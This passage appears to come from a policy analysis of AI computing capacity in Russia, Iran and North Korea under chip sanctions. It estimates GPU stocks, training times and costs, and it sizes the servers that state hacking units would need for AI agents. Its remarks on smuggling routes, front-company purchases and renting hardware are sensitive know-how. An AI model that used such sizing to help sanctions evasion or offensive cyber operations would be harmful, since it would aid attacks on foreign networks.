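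Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own* cites the Russian analysts TAdviser, who found that the country's market for GPU-based accelerators grew by about 20% in 2025, to 62.7 billion roubles. At 80 roubles to the dollar, that is about $780 million, enough for about 16,000 current Nvidia chips at $50,000 each. The number of data-centre accelerators sold must be far lower, because the best-selling card was the RTX 4060, a gaming card with eight gigabytes of memory. Nor does the growth show that supply improved, since scarcity raises prices and spending can rise even when fewer chips are sold.

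Sber, at least, has the money to buy chips. Gref planned to spend 350 billion roubles on AI in 2026, more than twice the 2025 figure, according to Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). A tenth of that would buy nearly 9,000 current chips at the same price, though a sanctioned bank might not find anyone willing to sell it that many. Smaller companies may not be able to afford them. Allen Maggard, an analyst at the Washington research group C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that Russia's defence industry can still afford Western chips for individual weapons, but its civilian technology sector cannot.

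Russian planners have called for far more GPUs than the supply allows. In late 2023 the quasi-official organisation Digital Economy proposed building ten supercomputers by 2030, apparently with 10,000 to 15,000 GPUs each. bne IntelliNews at one point gives that figure as the total for all ten, but the estimated cost of $6 billion would then come to at least $400,000 per GPU. Executives at the telecoms companies Rostelecom and MTS later named a lower target of 70,000 GPUs for the whole country by 2030. To reach that from 10,000 in five years, Russia would have to add about 1,500 eight-chip servers a year, whereas Kodik counts dozens.

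### Rising prices, and who reports them

Prices have risen too, though most published prices come from sellers of computing power. The supplier Gigant told CNews that dedicated GPU infrastructure for AI cost an average of 2.3 million roubles (about $29,000) a month in the first five months of 2026, 64% more than a year earlier. Gigant, which would benefit if customers ordered early, warns in CNews' *«Гигант — Компьютерные системы»: GPU-серверы становятся дефицитом из-за спроса на ИИ* (2026) of a shortage, higher prices and longer delivery times in 2027.

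MWS Cloud, part of MTS, estimated an even steeper increase. By its figures, the hardware to deploy one leading open model cost an average of 38.8 million roubles (about $485,000) in summer 2026, up from 13.7 million (about $170,000) a year earlier, CNews reported in August. For each year, MWS Cloud took popular models released in the spring and summer, worked out the fewest Nvidia accelerators that could run each one and process a single request of the maximum length, and added the price of the servers and network switches.

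Much of that increase comes from the larger models on the 2026 list. Moonshot's Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, was replaced by its successor K3, with 2.8 trillion, and Alibaba's entry grew from 235 billion parameters to 397 billion. MWS Cloud itself says that newer models need more memory and faster processors. To measure scarcity alone, it would have to price the same model in both years. The company also rents out computing power, so it benefits when buying a server looks expensive.

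The method also overstates the cost for an operator willing to use a smaller model. The 2026 average includes Kimi K3, but such an operator could choose the much smaller DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

A sales motive may also have influenced Kodik's figures. The article appears under the tag of Oberon, a Russian IT company, and is about businesses looking for new ways to buy GPU servers. Gref, too, has an interest in blaming Sber's lag on a shortage of chips rather than of talent. These sources are probably right that chips are scarce, since the trade data also point to a shortage, but their exact numbers are less trustworthy.

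### Russian servers, foreign chips

Russia makes AI servers, but not the accelerators inside them. In December 2025 the manufacturer Delta Computers presented the Sprut XL as the country's most powerful AI platform. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that the server's datasheet lists Intel processors and up to 20 Nvidia H200s, all banned from export to Russia. Twenty H200s would have 2,820 GB of memory, enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro at four bits with more than 1,000 GB to spare. Delta's founder admitted that "for now, we are on foreign chips" and said the company's own contribution was the server's design. The datasheet shows how many chips the server can hold, but it is not evidence that Delta has sold any with all 20 H200s installed.

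Another supplier, Graviton, goes further by using Russian-designed main processors. Its server has two of them, with 48 cores each, and slots for up to eight accelerators, which customers still have to fill with foreign chips. Tom's Hardware's *Russian firm starts shipments of AI systems based on homegrown CPUs* notes that Graviton names no particular accelerator, probably because the usual ones are under sanctions.

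Domestic factories will not solve this soon. The Wall Street Journal and Sokolov report that Russia hopes to produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030, a technology that the industry's leaders introduced in 2011. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* gives the goal as 65 nanometres, which is older still. That target may refer to lithography machines that Russia builds itself. Nvidia's A100 uses a 7-nanometre process, so under either plan a Russian accelerator would be far behind those in today's supercomputers.

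Sberbank bought 41.9% of Element, Russia's largest chipmaker, for 27 billion roubles in January 2026. Element produces about half of the country's microelectronics, but it makes parts for weapons and industry, not data-centre accelerators. Some Russian designers have turned to Chinese technology. Tramplin Electronics, for example, sells a processor called Irtysh, based on a design by the Chinese company Loongson. Irtysh is a main processor, like Graviton's, and does not replace a GPU.

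Russian state information systems and important critical infrastructure, such as power networks, are supposed to run on "trusted" combinations of hardware and software that meet national requirements. On 12 October 2026, a working group under a government subcommittee proposed allowing foreign GPUs in these systems because no domestic ones exist, according to CNews. The group also warned that foreign hardware may not work well with Russian software. The Ministry of Digital Development replied that all the relevant agencies would have to agree and that cybersecurity requirements would still apply.

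The proposal would allow foreign chips in more places but would not make them easier to get. It could increase competition for them if state bodies that had been waiting for a Russian accelerator start buying Nvidia cards. The change probably matters little to a hacking unit, since a server that runs a model for attacks on foreign networks is neither a public database nor part of the power grid.

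### Sberbank's search for Chinese chips

Sber wants to buy accelerators directly from China. During President Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Gref told Russian television that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia's GigaChat AI model*). He did not say which chips, but Huawei's Ascend 950 is the obvious candidate.

Huawei already cannot meet demand within China. ByteDance alone ordered $5.6 billion worth of the 950PR, and Alibaba and Tencent are also buying. Tom's Hardware estimates that a processor takes about eight months to manufacture, so Huawei cannot quickly increase its output for a new customer.

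No large sale of Ascend chips to Russia has become public. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for tracking who owns the world's AI chips assigns every Ascend to Chinese customers because Epoch has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. But the page dates from April, before Gref's remarks, and a sale to a sanctioned bank might not be announced.

Still, Sber's needs are small by Chinese standards. Ten thousand 950PRs would be 1.3% of Huawei's planned output for 2026. They would have about the same arithmetic throughput as 5,000 H100s, which might double Sber's computing power. The Chinese government could arrange such a sale. Huawei is already under American sanctions, so it has less to fear from selling to Russia than most Chinese companies do. The joint declaration from the May summit called for closer cooperation on AI but, as far as is known, promised no chips.

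Software would be another obstacle, because Sber developed GigaChat on Nvidia hardware. Sber could probably reuse some of DeepSeek's published code for Ascend chips in the 16 layers of GigaChat 4 that use DeepSeek's attention method, but it would have to adapt the other 48 layers itself.

### Thirteen days, or sixteen months

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, its flagship model of December 2024, in about 2.8 million GPU-hours. If Sber had 9,000 comparable chips and used them all for this, it would need

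2,800,000 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 311 hours

or about 13 days. That makes a model like V3 look easy for Russia, but the calculation is very optimistic.

DeepSeek used H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. An A100 is about 3.2 times slower and cannot do the eight-bit floating-point arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the training. If all of Sber's chips were A100s, the same training run would take at least 41 days.

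Sber also uses its accelerators to run GigaChat for the public and businesses, and other teams at the bank need them for speech and images. If this work took up two thirds of the chips, the remaining 3,000 would need four months for the training run. They would also have to be in one place with fast connections between them. Sber has collected its chips over several years through middlemen, so they may well be of different types and in different buildings, which would make a single large run slower or impossible.

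DeepSeek's figure also leaves out earlier experiments and failed runs. If these took three times as much computing as the final run, which is only a guess, Sber would need about 16 months for the whole project. A Chinese company with ten times as many chips could do it in seven weeks. By the time Sber had finished, its competitors would have released several newer models.

GigaChat 4 shows that Sber's situation is better than this worst case. The company released three flagship models in about a year, so it either has a good number of H100s, keeps more of its chips free for training, or runs fewer experiments because it adopts designs that DeepSeek has already tested. The last is certainly part of the explanation.

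### The small demand of a hacking unit

Hosting a trained model takes far less hardware than training one. One Chervonenkis node has eight A100s with 640 GB of memory in total, as much as the H100 server that could run 300 agents on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The A100s read their memory more slowly, at about 16,000 GB per second in total, but that would still allow up to about 50 tokens per second for each agent. The node could also hold GigaChat 4 at four bits per parameter.

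If Russia gave ten hacking units two such servers each, they would use 160 accelerators, less than 2% of the lowest published estimate of the national stock. Chervonenkis alone has ten times as many. Even if Kodik is right that only dozens of GPU servers entered Russia through parallel import in 2026, 20 of them with eight data-centre accelerators each would be enough for all ten units. The units would also need little replacement hardware, though they could not count on Nvidia's warranty.

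A unit with a budget but no political influence could get the hardware in ordinary ways:

- **Renting.** The Russian cloud company Selectel offers H100s and H200s as well as cheaper cards. At Gigant's average price, dedicated infrastructure would cost about $345,000 a year, although that average says nothing about how many chips a customer gets.
- **Leasing.** Sber supplies servers with GigaChat already installed on a 36-month lease, according to www1.ru's *Sber launches AI servers for lease* (2026). A property developer was the first customer.
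- **Buying.** RDW Computers sells a server with room for four H100s. With 320 GB of memory, it could just hold DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at four bits and would comfortably run a more compressed version.

A front company that ordered one or two servers would not attract attention. CNews interviewed large Russian customers in the summer of 2026 and found that most wanted moderate configurations for running models and agents, not the biggest clusters.

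Reinforcement learning on hacking tasks would take more servers, perhaps a few dozen for a large model, and at that scale a unit would compete with Sber and Yandex for scarce chips. The state controls Sber, so it could give the unit priority, but no public evidence shows that it has.

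## Iran's national AI platform under sanctions and war

Iran has lacked legal access to Nvidia chips and American cloud services for much longer than Russia has. It therefore planned a national AI platform on hardware inside the country, where no foreign company could cut it off. Developers presented a prototype in March 2025, but on 6 April 2026 a US-Israeli airstrike hit the Tehran data centre that supported it. Officials do not seem to have published how many chips Iran had before the strike or how many it has left. Its AI budgets would have paid for a few hundred data-centre accelerators, perhaps a thousand, compared with the 13,500 or so that Yandex and Sber may own. That is too few to train a competitive model, but a hacking unit could still run and adapt one published by others.

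### From a directive to a prototype

In November 2021 Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, told the country to become one of the world's top ten in AI. Officials turned this into a roadmap for 2032 that called for $8 billion of investment and 600,000 trained experts, according to *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a study by the American security company Recorded Future. Khamenei later warned that an international body might regulate AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency does nuclear technology, and urged Iranians to master AI themselves.

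In the first years, Iran mostly created new offices. A National AI Organization opened in July 2024. Before it opened, the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which answers only to the Supreme Leader, checked the organization's statutes and 18,000 supporting documents for Western influence. Eight months after the opening, a semi-official news agency suggested that the government might dissolve the organization.

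Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology, was responsible for the platform and worked with Sharif University of Technology, a leading engineering university in Tehran. The team showed Khamenei a demonstration in January 2025 and unveiled the prototype on 15 March. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) reports that nearly 100 researchers took part. The researchers described a layered platform with GPUs at the bottom, language and image models above them, then agents, and finally applications for particular industries.

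Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads a research institute involved in the project, said the platform used no foreign company's programming interface. It would also keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet, because it ran on the country's national network.

Afshin set out a timetable at the unveiling, according to *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform* from CISTC, a centre under his own office. The table compares his promises, and a few earlier ones, with what followed.

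| Promise | Promised for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of the platform | Mid-2025 | Shown on 15 March 2025 |
| First GPU data centre | Early 2025, then May | Promised again in August, for late September |
| Access for specialists and companies | September 2025 | 12 universities and nearly 20 companies connected, date unclear |
| Public test version | September 2025 | Experimental use in some fields by about the end of 2025 |
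| Final public release | March 2026 | War from 28 February; no launch known |

The prototype arrived early but the hardware was late, and the government's accounts of the hardware are hard to reconcile. CISTC credited the March prototype to a "robust" GPU farm that Iran had already established, yet five months later Afshin was still working to bring all the GPUs online. Most likely, only some of the chips were running in March. In August, Afshin said Iran had obtained the equipment but warned of a slight delay "due to the country's circumstances", according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. Iran had fought a 12-day war with Israel that June.

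Days later, Iran again unveiled a national AI platform, which TV BRICS's *Iran unveils national AI platform to boost tech infrastructure and data security* (2025) describes as a tool for decision-making across government. It may have been a new part of the Sharif platform or a separate product.

The platform's final release was due about three weeks into the war with the United States and Israel. No announcement of a launch seems to have followed, but that is weak evidence that the launch didn't happen, since the authorities had cut most Iranians off from the internet for much of the winter and spring.

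### How many chips

Afshin and his deputies repeatedly announced the GPU farm between December 2024 and August 2025 but, as far as is known, never gave the number or type of its chips. The trade news site DCD noted the omission after the first announcement and pointed out that American rules barred the obvious candidates, Nvidia's A100 and H100. ANA's *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI* (2025) quotes an aide to Afshin who promised three farms, the first at a university. One was planned for Tehran and another for Kish Island, a free-trade zone in the Persian Gulf.

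The budget gives a rough ceiling on GPU spending. Afshin's office spent a large part of its budget for the Iranian year 1403 (which ended in March 2025) on GPUs, according to CISTC's *VP: Robust AI infrastructure put in place in Iran*. The Tehran Times put that year's funding for AI development at 50 trillion rials, or about $100 million. Recorded Future warns that Iranian dollar figures often ignore real exchange rates. At the early 2025 street rate of about 900,000 rials to the dollar, the funding was worth about $56 million.

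The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* reported in December 2025 that Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for GPUs on grey markets. If an H100 normally costs $30,000, Iran would pay about $90,000. At that price, the whole $100 million would buy about 1,100 H100s, and half of $56 million would buy about 310. Iran may have bought older or weaker cards instead, which would raise the number of cards but probably not add much computing power.

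Three hundred H100s would still be useful. Running at 40% of their rated speed, they could train a 14-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens in about 80 days, while a single eight-chip server would need eight years. Training DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would take the 300 chips about 14 months. The 80-day and 14-month estimates assume that all the chips are in one place, have fast connections, and run without interruption.

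Iran also has older supercomputers, including Simorgh, which Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran launched in 2021. State media put its speed at 0.56 petaflops, according to DCD's *Iran launches its most powerful supercomputer built with black market tech*. If state media used the same arithmetic as the TOP500 ranking, about 40 of the A100 chips in Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer would match it. Officials presented Simorgh as the work of Iranian engineers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Iran*, Atwood (2025) contrasts this claim with reports that the machine contains American chips, and argues that such projects depend on the illicit markets they are supposed to make unnecessary.

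Isfahan University of Technology has a larger cluster, with 84 nodes and 2.24 petaflops, according to the university's *The NHPCC*. Its 5,632 AMD processor cores could supply only about an eighth of that, so most of it must come from GPUs. The remainder is equivalent to about 100 A100s if the university counted in 64-bit arithmetic, or about six if it counted in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI.

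The cluster's network would make it poorly suited to training a large model. The university lists a "gigabit" network. If that means one gigabit per second, two nodes that each held a 14-billion-parameter model would need almost four minutes to exchange one full set of 16-bit corrections, and training requires many thousands of these exchanges. Running a model inside a single node avoids the problem. The nodes have about 240 GB of main memory on average, which is too little for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at four bits but enough for the heavily compressed one-bit versions.

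The best chips that any Iranian institution is known to offer are at Amirkabir University of Technology. On an undated page, *The High Performance Computing Research Center (HPCRC)*, the university calls its centre the country's only public provider of Nvidia H200s. The university doesn't say how many it has, but three would hold DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at four bits with room for working memory. The H200 went on sale in 2024 and is only one generation behind Nvidia's current chips, so its presence in Iran counts against a common view of Iranian smuggling. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, for example, told The National that Iran could bring in small batches of "legacy" chips. He may still be right that the batches are small.

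Iran has obtained its hardware mainly through the United Arab Emirates, and also through China, Turkey and India, according to a European Union report that Iran International cites. The Emirati route has probably become harder to use since Iran attacked Gulf states in the 2026 war.

Iran is a long way from making its own AI chips. In December 2024 Afshin announced the Sahand project, which is meant to produce extremely pure silicon wafers as the first step towards an Iranian supply chain. Recorded Future found a new two-million-square-foot building on satellite images near a silica plant in the area. To turn wafers into accelerators, Iran would also need lithography machines, fast memory and design software. China, with far greater resources, still struggles with the first two.

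### Persian models on foreign weights

A model downloaded from China or the United States and installed at Sharif would satisfy the promise to use no foreign programming interfaces, because the promise only restricts who runs the model. The platform's developers said they had built it on an open-source framework, but that does not establish where its models came from either.

Masoud Tajrishi, Sharif's president, has come closest to claiming a domestically built model. He said in April 2026 that the university had spent two years training AI models in Persian and had done all the research domestically, because sanctions and competition kept other countries from sharing their knowledge (Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*). His description could also fit a foreign model trained further on Persian text, since he did not mention the models'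 sizes or whether the team had trained them from scratch.

The record is clearer for Part AI, a Tehran developer that had published six open models by early 2025, including Persian versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's BERT. Llama 3.1 is a chat model released in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. BERT dates from 2018, has a few hundred million parameters and is used to sort and search text rather than to chat.

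A developer under sanctions can get a modern model by fine-tuning an existing one. Training the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 further on a billion tokens of Persian takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations (6 × 8 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens), which an eight-H100 server would finish in about four hours. Meta's original training run used about 15 trillion tokens, so it took about 15,000 times as much computing.

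Part AI and Amirkabir also built a leaderboard with more than 40,000 test samples and used it to compare 25 open models in Persian. The leaderboard may be more useful than another small model to a country that cannot train its own large one, because developers can use it to choose which foreign model to start from.

Other projects are harder to judge. In late 2024 Afshin reviewed a team at Tarbiat Modares University that was designing a "native" Iranian language model, and in March 2025 he announced plans for a large open-source Persian one. Neither seems to have led to a published flagship model like Sber's GigaChat. A small group of young developers made Rakhsh AI, a Persian chatbot that also creates images and works on the domestic network. Alireza Karami, a specialist in industrial AI, told The National that Iranian models were "impressive but small in scale".

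This does little harm to hackers who attack foreign networks, because they work mostly with code and their targets' languages, and the large foreign models handle Persian better with each generation. A Persian model would be more useful to the services that monitor Iranians at home, for example for sorting intercepted messages.

### The strike on Sharif University

News reports disagree about whether the attack came on 5 or 6 April 2026, but 6 April is the right date by local time. In an open letter, Tajrishi put it in the early hours of 6 April (Sharif University of Technology (2026)), and the Associated Press, in Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026), also reported a strike on Monday morning, 6 April. The Turkish agency Anadolu wrote "Sunday evening", according to The Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes*.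 The difference may be due to time zones, since it was still Sunday evening in Washington when it was early Monday in Tehran.

The target was the university's information and communication technology centre. Anadolu reported that the data centre there supported the national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. According to Tajrishi, Sharif also used its infrastructure to serve hundreds of companies.

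Descriptions of the damage range from severe to total. Tajrishi said the attackers had "destroyed the entire infrastructure", and his letter lists servers and research data that the university had gathered over decades. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) cites state media reports of damage to the data centre, a mosque and laboratories. Mohammed Vesal, an economics professor there, told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down. Tajrishi had reason to stress the losses because he was asking foreign universities to condemn the attack, but Al Jazeera's reporter photographed a wrecked building at the site the next day.

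At least part of the national GPU farm was probably in that building. The government had planned the first farm for a university, Sharif was the government's partner on the platform, and Hossein Asadi, who represented Sharif in the project, also directed a "Rapid Processing Center". If the government had built the farms planned for Kish Island and the third site by then, some of the chips would have been safe.

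Officials did not list what survived. Mohammad Reza Aref, the first vice president, wrote that Iran's knowledge was not "embedded in concrete", according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). His point holds for software, since anyone can download the platform's open-source components and any foreign weights again, and Part AI's models are on a public site. Persian models that Sharif had trained but not published would survive only if somebody kept a copy elsewhere. The accelerators would be the slowest part to replace, since Iran would have to smuggle in each replacement.

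The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan had sanctioned Sharif for work connected with Iran's military, missile or nuclear programmes. Israel said it would attack what it called military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. By the day after the strike, neither Israel nor the United States had given an official reason for hitting the main academic centres. Iranian media close to the Revolutionary Guards accused a former Sharif professor, without evidence, of leaking the building's coordinates, and he replied that the building was marked on Google Maps.

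Strikes damaged or came close to other computing sites. Middle East Eye reported that Isfahan University of Technology was attacked twice and that several buildings were damaged, but it is unclear whether the cluster was in one of them. Afshin said in May that the strikes had hit about 32 research centres, according to Iran International's *Iran says 32 scientific centers hit in US-Israeli strikes* (2026).

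In June he told a press conference that a "major investment" had expanded the country's processing capacity and that national AI platforms were helping dozens of technology firms to grow, according to *Iran ranks among world’s top 14 countries in AI knowledge creation* (2026), by the state broadcaster Press TV. His published remarks included no chip numbers and did not mention the strike. He may have been describing money spent before the war, or Iran may have had more capacity outside Sharif than it had disclosed. Without figures, his statement is not evidence that the platform had recovered.

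Sharif, at least, has resumed work on AI. Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026) reported on 29 November that the university had opened a centre to reduce energy waste in industry, as part of closer cooperation with companies. Such a centre can do a good deal with small models and ordinary computers, so its opening does not show that the data centre is working again. It is not clear whether the national platform was running again in autumn 2026.

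### Internet shutdowns and power cuts

Iran's government shut down the internet for 88 days from 8 January 2026, during mass protests, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026). Such a shutdown cuts ordinary users off from every foreign AI service, whatever the provider's policy. The platform's developers had prepared for that by putting it on the national network. But they had also concentrated it in a known building, so it would stop working if the servers there failed.

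Self-hosted models keep working during an internet shutdown but are harder to keep up to date, because developers cannot download new weights, software or documentation. But one good connection would be enough to get a new model into the country. At 100 megabits per second, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would take about 11 hours to download, and couriers could then deliver copies.

State hackers are probably the last people in Iran to lose internet access during a shutdown, since they need it to attack foreign networks. The shutdowns do more harm to the universities and companies that would have built a domestic alternative to foreign AI models.

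Iran had frequent power cuts even before the war. Soliman argues that the country has plenty of oil and gas but lacks the steady power supply, modern grid and cooling that large data centres need. The war made this worse. Most Iranian power stations burn gas, and the country lost a third of its gas capacity, according to an Iran International headline published before the winter of 2026.

This is a serious obstacle for a national AI industry, but a fairly minor one at the scale Iran has reached. Three hundred H100s in 38 servers would draw about 380 kilowatts, or perhaps 500 with cooling, which one large diesel generator can supply. A single server needs about ten kilowatts, and a computer with one gaming card needs about one kilowatt.

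Power cuts disrupt training more than inference. If the power fails during a training run, the developers have to restart from the last saved copy of the model and lose any progress made since. If the 80-day run described above lost two hours a day to a power cut and another hour to restarting and repeating work, it would take about 91 days, or longer if surges damaged any chips. Someone using a finished model only has to wait for the power to return and resubmit the request.

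### Isolation, speed and smuggled chips

Observers disagree about how much progress Iran has made in AI. Recorded Future concluded in April 2025 that economic isolation and tight state control had almost certainly held it back. Funding levels support the point about isolation. In early 2025 a national fund agreed to provide $15.6 million for AI projects and another $100 million in loans, while the Emirates' AI budget was about $1.2 billion and Saudi Arabia's about $2 billion. As evidence of state control, Recorded Future describes overlapping agencies that competed to run AI policy. It also argues that the government diverted scarce researchers from science to engineering for the state, such as the 70 professors who reportedly worked on AI assistants for officials.

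Iranian programmers later delivered the platform's prototype ahead of schedule, but the GPU farm, which depended on foreign chips, fell months behind.

Avi Davidi, an Israeli analyst, takes Iran's progress more seriously. In *Iran's AI revolution is moving faster than we think*, he writes that Iran is advancing "with surprising speed". He points to a national AI document from June 2024, coordination among ministries, universities and the armed forces, and the experimental platform, which he says is in use in medicine, transport and education. He also cites parliament's approval of a National AI Organization in late 2025. That seems to be the body that had already opened in July 2024 and faced dissolution in March 2025, so the approval is better evidence of the muddle Recorded Future describes than of speed.

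Most of Davidi's other evidence consists of plans and speeches. He gives no chip counts, model sizes or test scores. He concedes that Iran's own platforms "lag far behind", and he thinks this is why Iranian hackers still rely on Western models. According to Iran International's *Iran’s military increasingly turns to ChatGPT and other AI tools* (2026), the Financial Times reported in May 2026 that the country's military and cyber units were increasingly using ChatGPT and Gemini. Davidi has worked on Iran for one Israeli ministry and joined another in December 2025. His warning not to dismiss Iran's intentions is fair, but his evidence mainly concerns those intentions.

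People who work on AI in Iran complain about hardware. Karami said that Iranian developers rely on "smuggled chips and second-tier solutions", which slows them down and makes their systems less reliable. Asadi admitted that Iran compared badly with its neighbours on AI indicators and was publishing fewer research articles. His admission is more credible because he made it at the unveiling of his own platform. Afshin's claim that Iran ranks among the top 12 to 14 countries in AI "knowledge creation" refers to scientific output, and a country can publish many papers with few accelerators.

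The specialists' account is the most convincing of the three, and it agrees with half of Recorded Future's. It also explains why Davidi can see so much activity but so few results. Ministries can found organisations and programmers can assemble a prototype without many chips, but serving a whole country or training a large model requires many.

Recorded Future measures Iran against its goal of joining the world's top ten in AI, and Karami compares Iran's models with GPT and the Emirates' Falcon. Iran has failed by those standards, but none of these assessments was made with hacking units in mind, and such units need far less.

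### What Iran could still run

The strike does not seem to have taken away anything a small group needs. Small models run on gaming cards, which are easier to smuggle than data-centre chips and are privately owned across the country. A single user who accepts slow output could also run DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a computer with such a card and about 512 GB of main memory. Even at three times the normal price, a security service could afford many of these machines, and airstrikes could not hit them all.

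An eight-accelerator server, enough for several hundred agents, might cost an Iranian buyer $1.2 million instead of $400,000. Amirkabir has H200s, so suitable chips do reach the country, and Iran could probably equip a few hacking units by buying such servers. The Revolutionary Guards and the regular forces run their own research organisations and universities. It is unknown how many accelerators they have, but any they have would not have appeared in Afshin's announcements or been at Sharif.

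Iran could also fine-tune models, since Part AI did so before the war and the same servers can handle it. Reinforcement learning on hacking tasks would be harder, because it might occupy 30 servers for weeks. At Iranian prices, those servers would cost about $36 million, more than a third of the country's reported AI budget for the year to March 2025. The national GPU farm would have been the obvious place for this work. If Sharif lost most of its chips, Iran would have to buy servers from smugglers again, with a weaker economy and less help from the Emirates.

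Iran could barely have trained a large model from scratch before the war, and will not be able to for some years. It could perhaps still train a small one, but that would be worse than many models anyone can download. Iranian operators who lost their accounts with American AI services would therefore depend on foreign developers continuing to publish model weights, and unlike Russian operators, they have no major domestic model to use instead.

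## North Korea's graphics cards, researchers and operators abroad

The AI hardware documented inside North Korea consists of older Nvidia gaming graphics cards and some Qualcomm chips. There seems to be no public evidence of data-centre accelerators in the country. In November 2026 North Korea presented its first chatbot, which South Korean analysts think is an adapted foreign model. Domestic computing probably matters less to North Korea than to the other three states, because many of its operators live in China, Russia and elsewhere, where they can buy or rent ordinary hardware. Most claims about North Korean AI rest on a few scientific papers, state media or South Korean intelligence.

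### A card that Nvidia never sold

The hardware evidence comes mainly from the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a Seoul think tank tied to South Korea's intelligence service. Its report of 30 November 2025 found that North Korean researchers had used Nvidia cards in recent AI studies, although American sanctions bar such cards from the country. Particle.news' *South Korean Report*, the crypto news site Parameter and Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* all identify the card as a "GeForce RTX 2700", but Nvidia has never sold a card with that name. The three summaries probably took the number from the same place, so their agreement does not make it more reliable.

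Someone most likely swapped two digits of RTX 2070, a mid-range gaming card from 2018 with 8 GB of memory. Other cards in that series originally came with 6 to 11 GB, so the amount of memory would not be very different if it was one of those.

Patrick's headline goes further than the evidence. INSS found the cards used in academic work on recognizing faces, tracking several moving objects, synthesizing voices and identifying accents. The researchers worked at the Academy of Sciences' mathematics institute and at what Particle.news calls "Pyongyang Lee University", apparently a mistranslation of "University of Science". INSS warned that the techniques could help with deepfakes and cryptocurrency theft, but the summaries cite no theft that used these cards. Parameter also reports that North Korea had not deployed cutting-edge AI models.

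A later INSS follow-up found that North Korea relies on older Nvidia cards and Qualcomm chips for military, surveillance and cyber purposes, according to an NK News summary on Ground News, *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*. Qualcomm is best known for phone processors. Older ones can run small recognition models, and recent high-end ones can also run language models with a few billion parameters. Such hardware suits the lightweight algorithms for places with little power and little data described in MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025).

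Research papers are a useful source on the hardware academics have, because scientists often state what they used. But the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence agency behind much of North Korea's hacking, does not publish its experiments and may have better machines.

### What eight gigabytes can hold

An 8 GB card can hold a model of about 13 billion parameters, assuming four bits per parameter and the usual extra 20% for working memory. Ministral 3 14B would need 8.4 GB, which is slightly too much, but Yandex's eight-billion-parameter YandexGPT 5 Lite would fit easily. An RTX 2070 reads its memory at 448 GB per second, so it could generate at most 112 tokens per second with YandexGPT 5 Lite.

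A user who accepts slower output can get around the card's limit by running a model from main memory. Sber's GigaChat 4 37B needs about 22 GB at four bits, so it would fit in an ordinary computer with 32 GB. That memory can be read at about 50 GB per second and each token requires reading about 2 GB, so the computer could produce at most about 25 tokens per second without a graphics card. The larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would fill 39 of these cards at four bits, not counting working memory, and the cards would spend much of their time waiting for one another.

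A single RTX 2070 could also fine-tune a small, eight-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens in roughly two to five days if most of the model's weights stayed frozen. The time depends on the precision of the arithmetic.

Training the same eight-billion-parameter model from scratch on ten trillion tokens would take about 630 years on one card, and more than six years on a hundred cards even if they worked together perfectly. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens would take two months on one card. That model could probably write passable Korean, but it would contain little factual knowledge and be nearly useless for hacking. A North Korean institute could therefore truthfully claim to have trained its own language model on gaming cards, even if the model had little practical use.

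### Faces, weather and artillery

North Korea's AI work dates back to the 1990s, according to *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, published by 38 North, an American website that specialises in the country. The paper mentions a 1998 AI program called Eunbyul. The government set up an AI research institute in 2013, which is now part of the Ministry of Information Industry. A year later, Kim Il Sung University opened a centre for speech and text recognition, simultaneous interpretation and the analysis of large data sets. Many other universities have introduced AI programmes since 2018.

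Some of this has reached products. In 2020 a North Korean company launched two phones that it said could recognise faces, voices, fingerprints and text. Another company advertised surveillance cameras that use neural networks. It also claimed to work with technology firms from more than 20 countries, but the only evidence for that is its own flyer.

38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* has the most systematic count of North Korean AI research. It searched an international database using about 800 technical terms and found 161 North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023 that potentially involved AI. North Korea ranked 145th of 160 countries, with about as many papers as Togo, while China had about 860,000.

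Some of the 161 papers have little to do with AI, because the search terms included general statistical methods. But the database leaves out North Korea's own journals, where much of the work appears. 윤 (2025), in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, a study of North Korean strategy on AI and cyberspace, lists 19 papers on these subjects in the January 2025 issues of three domestic journals. If those journals come out four times a year with similar contents, they publish about 76 such papers a year, compared with 23 a year in the international count.

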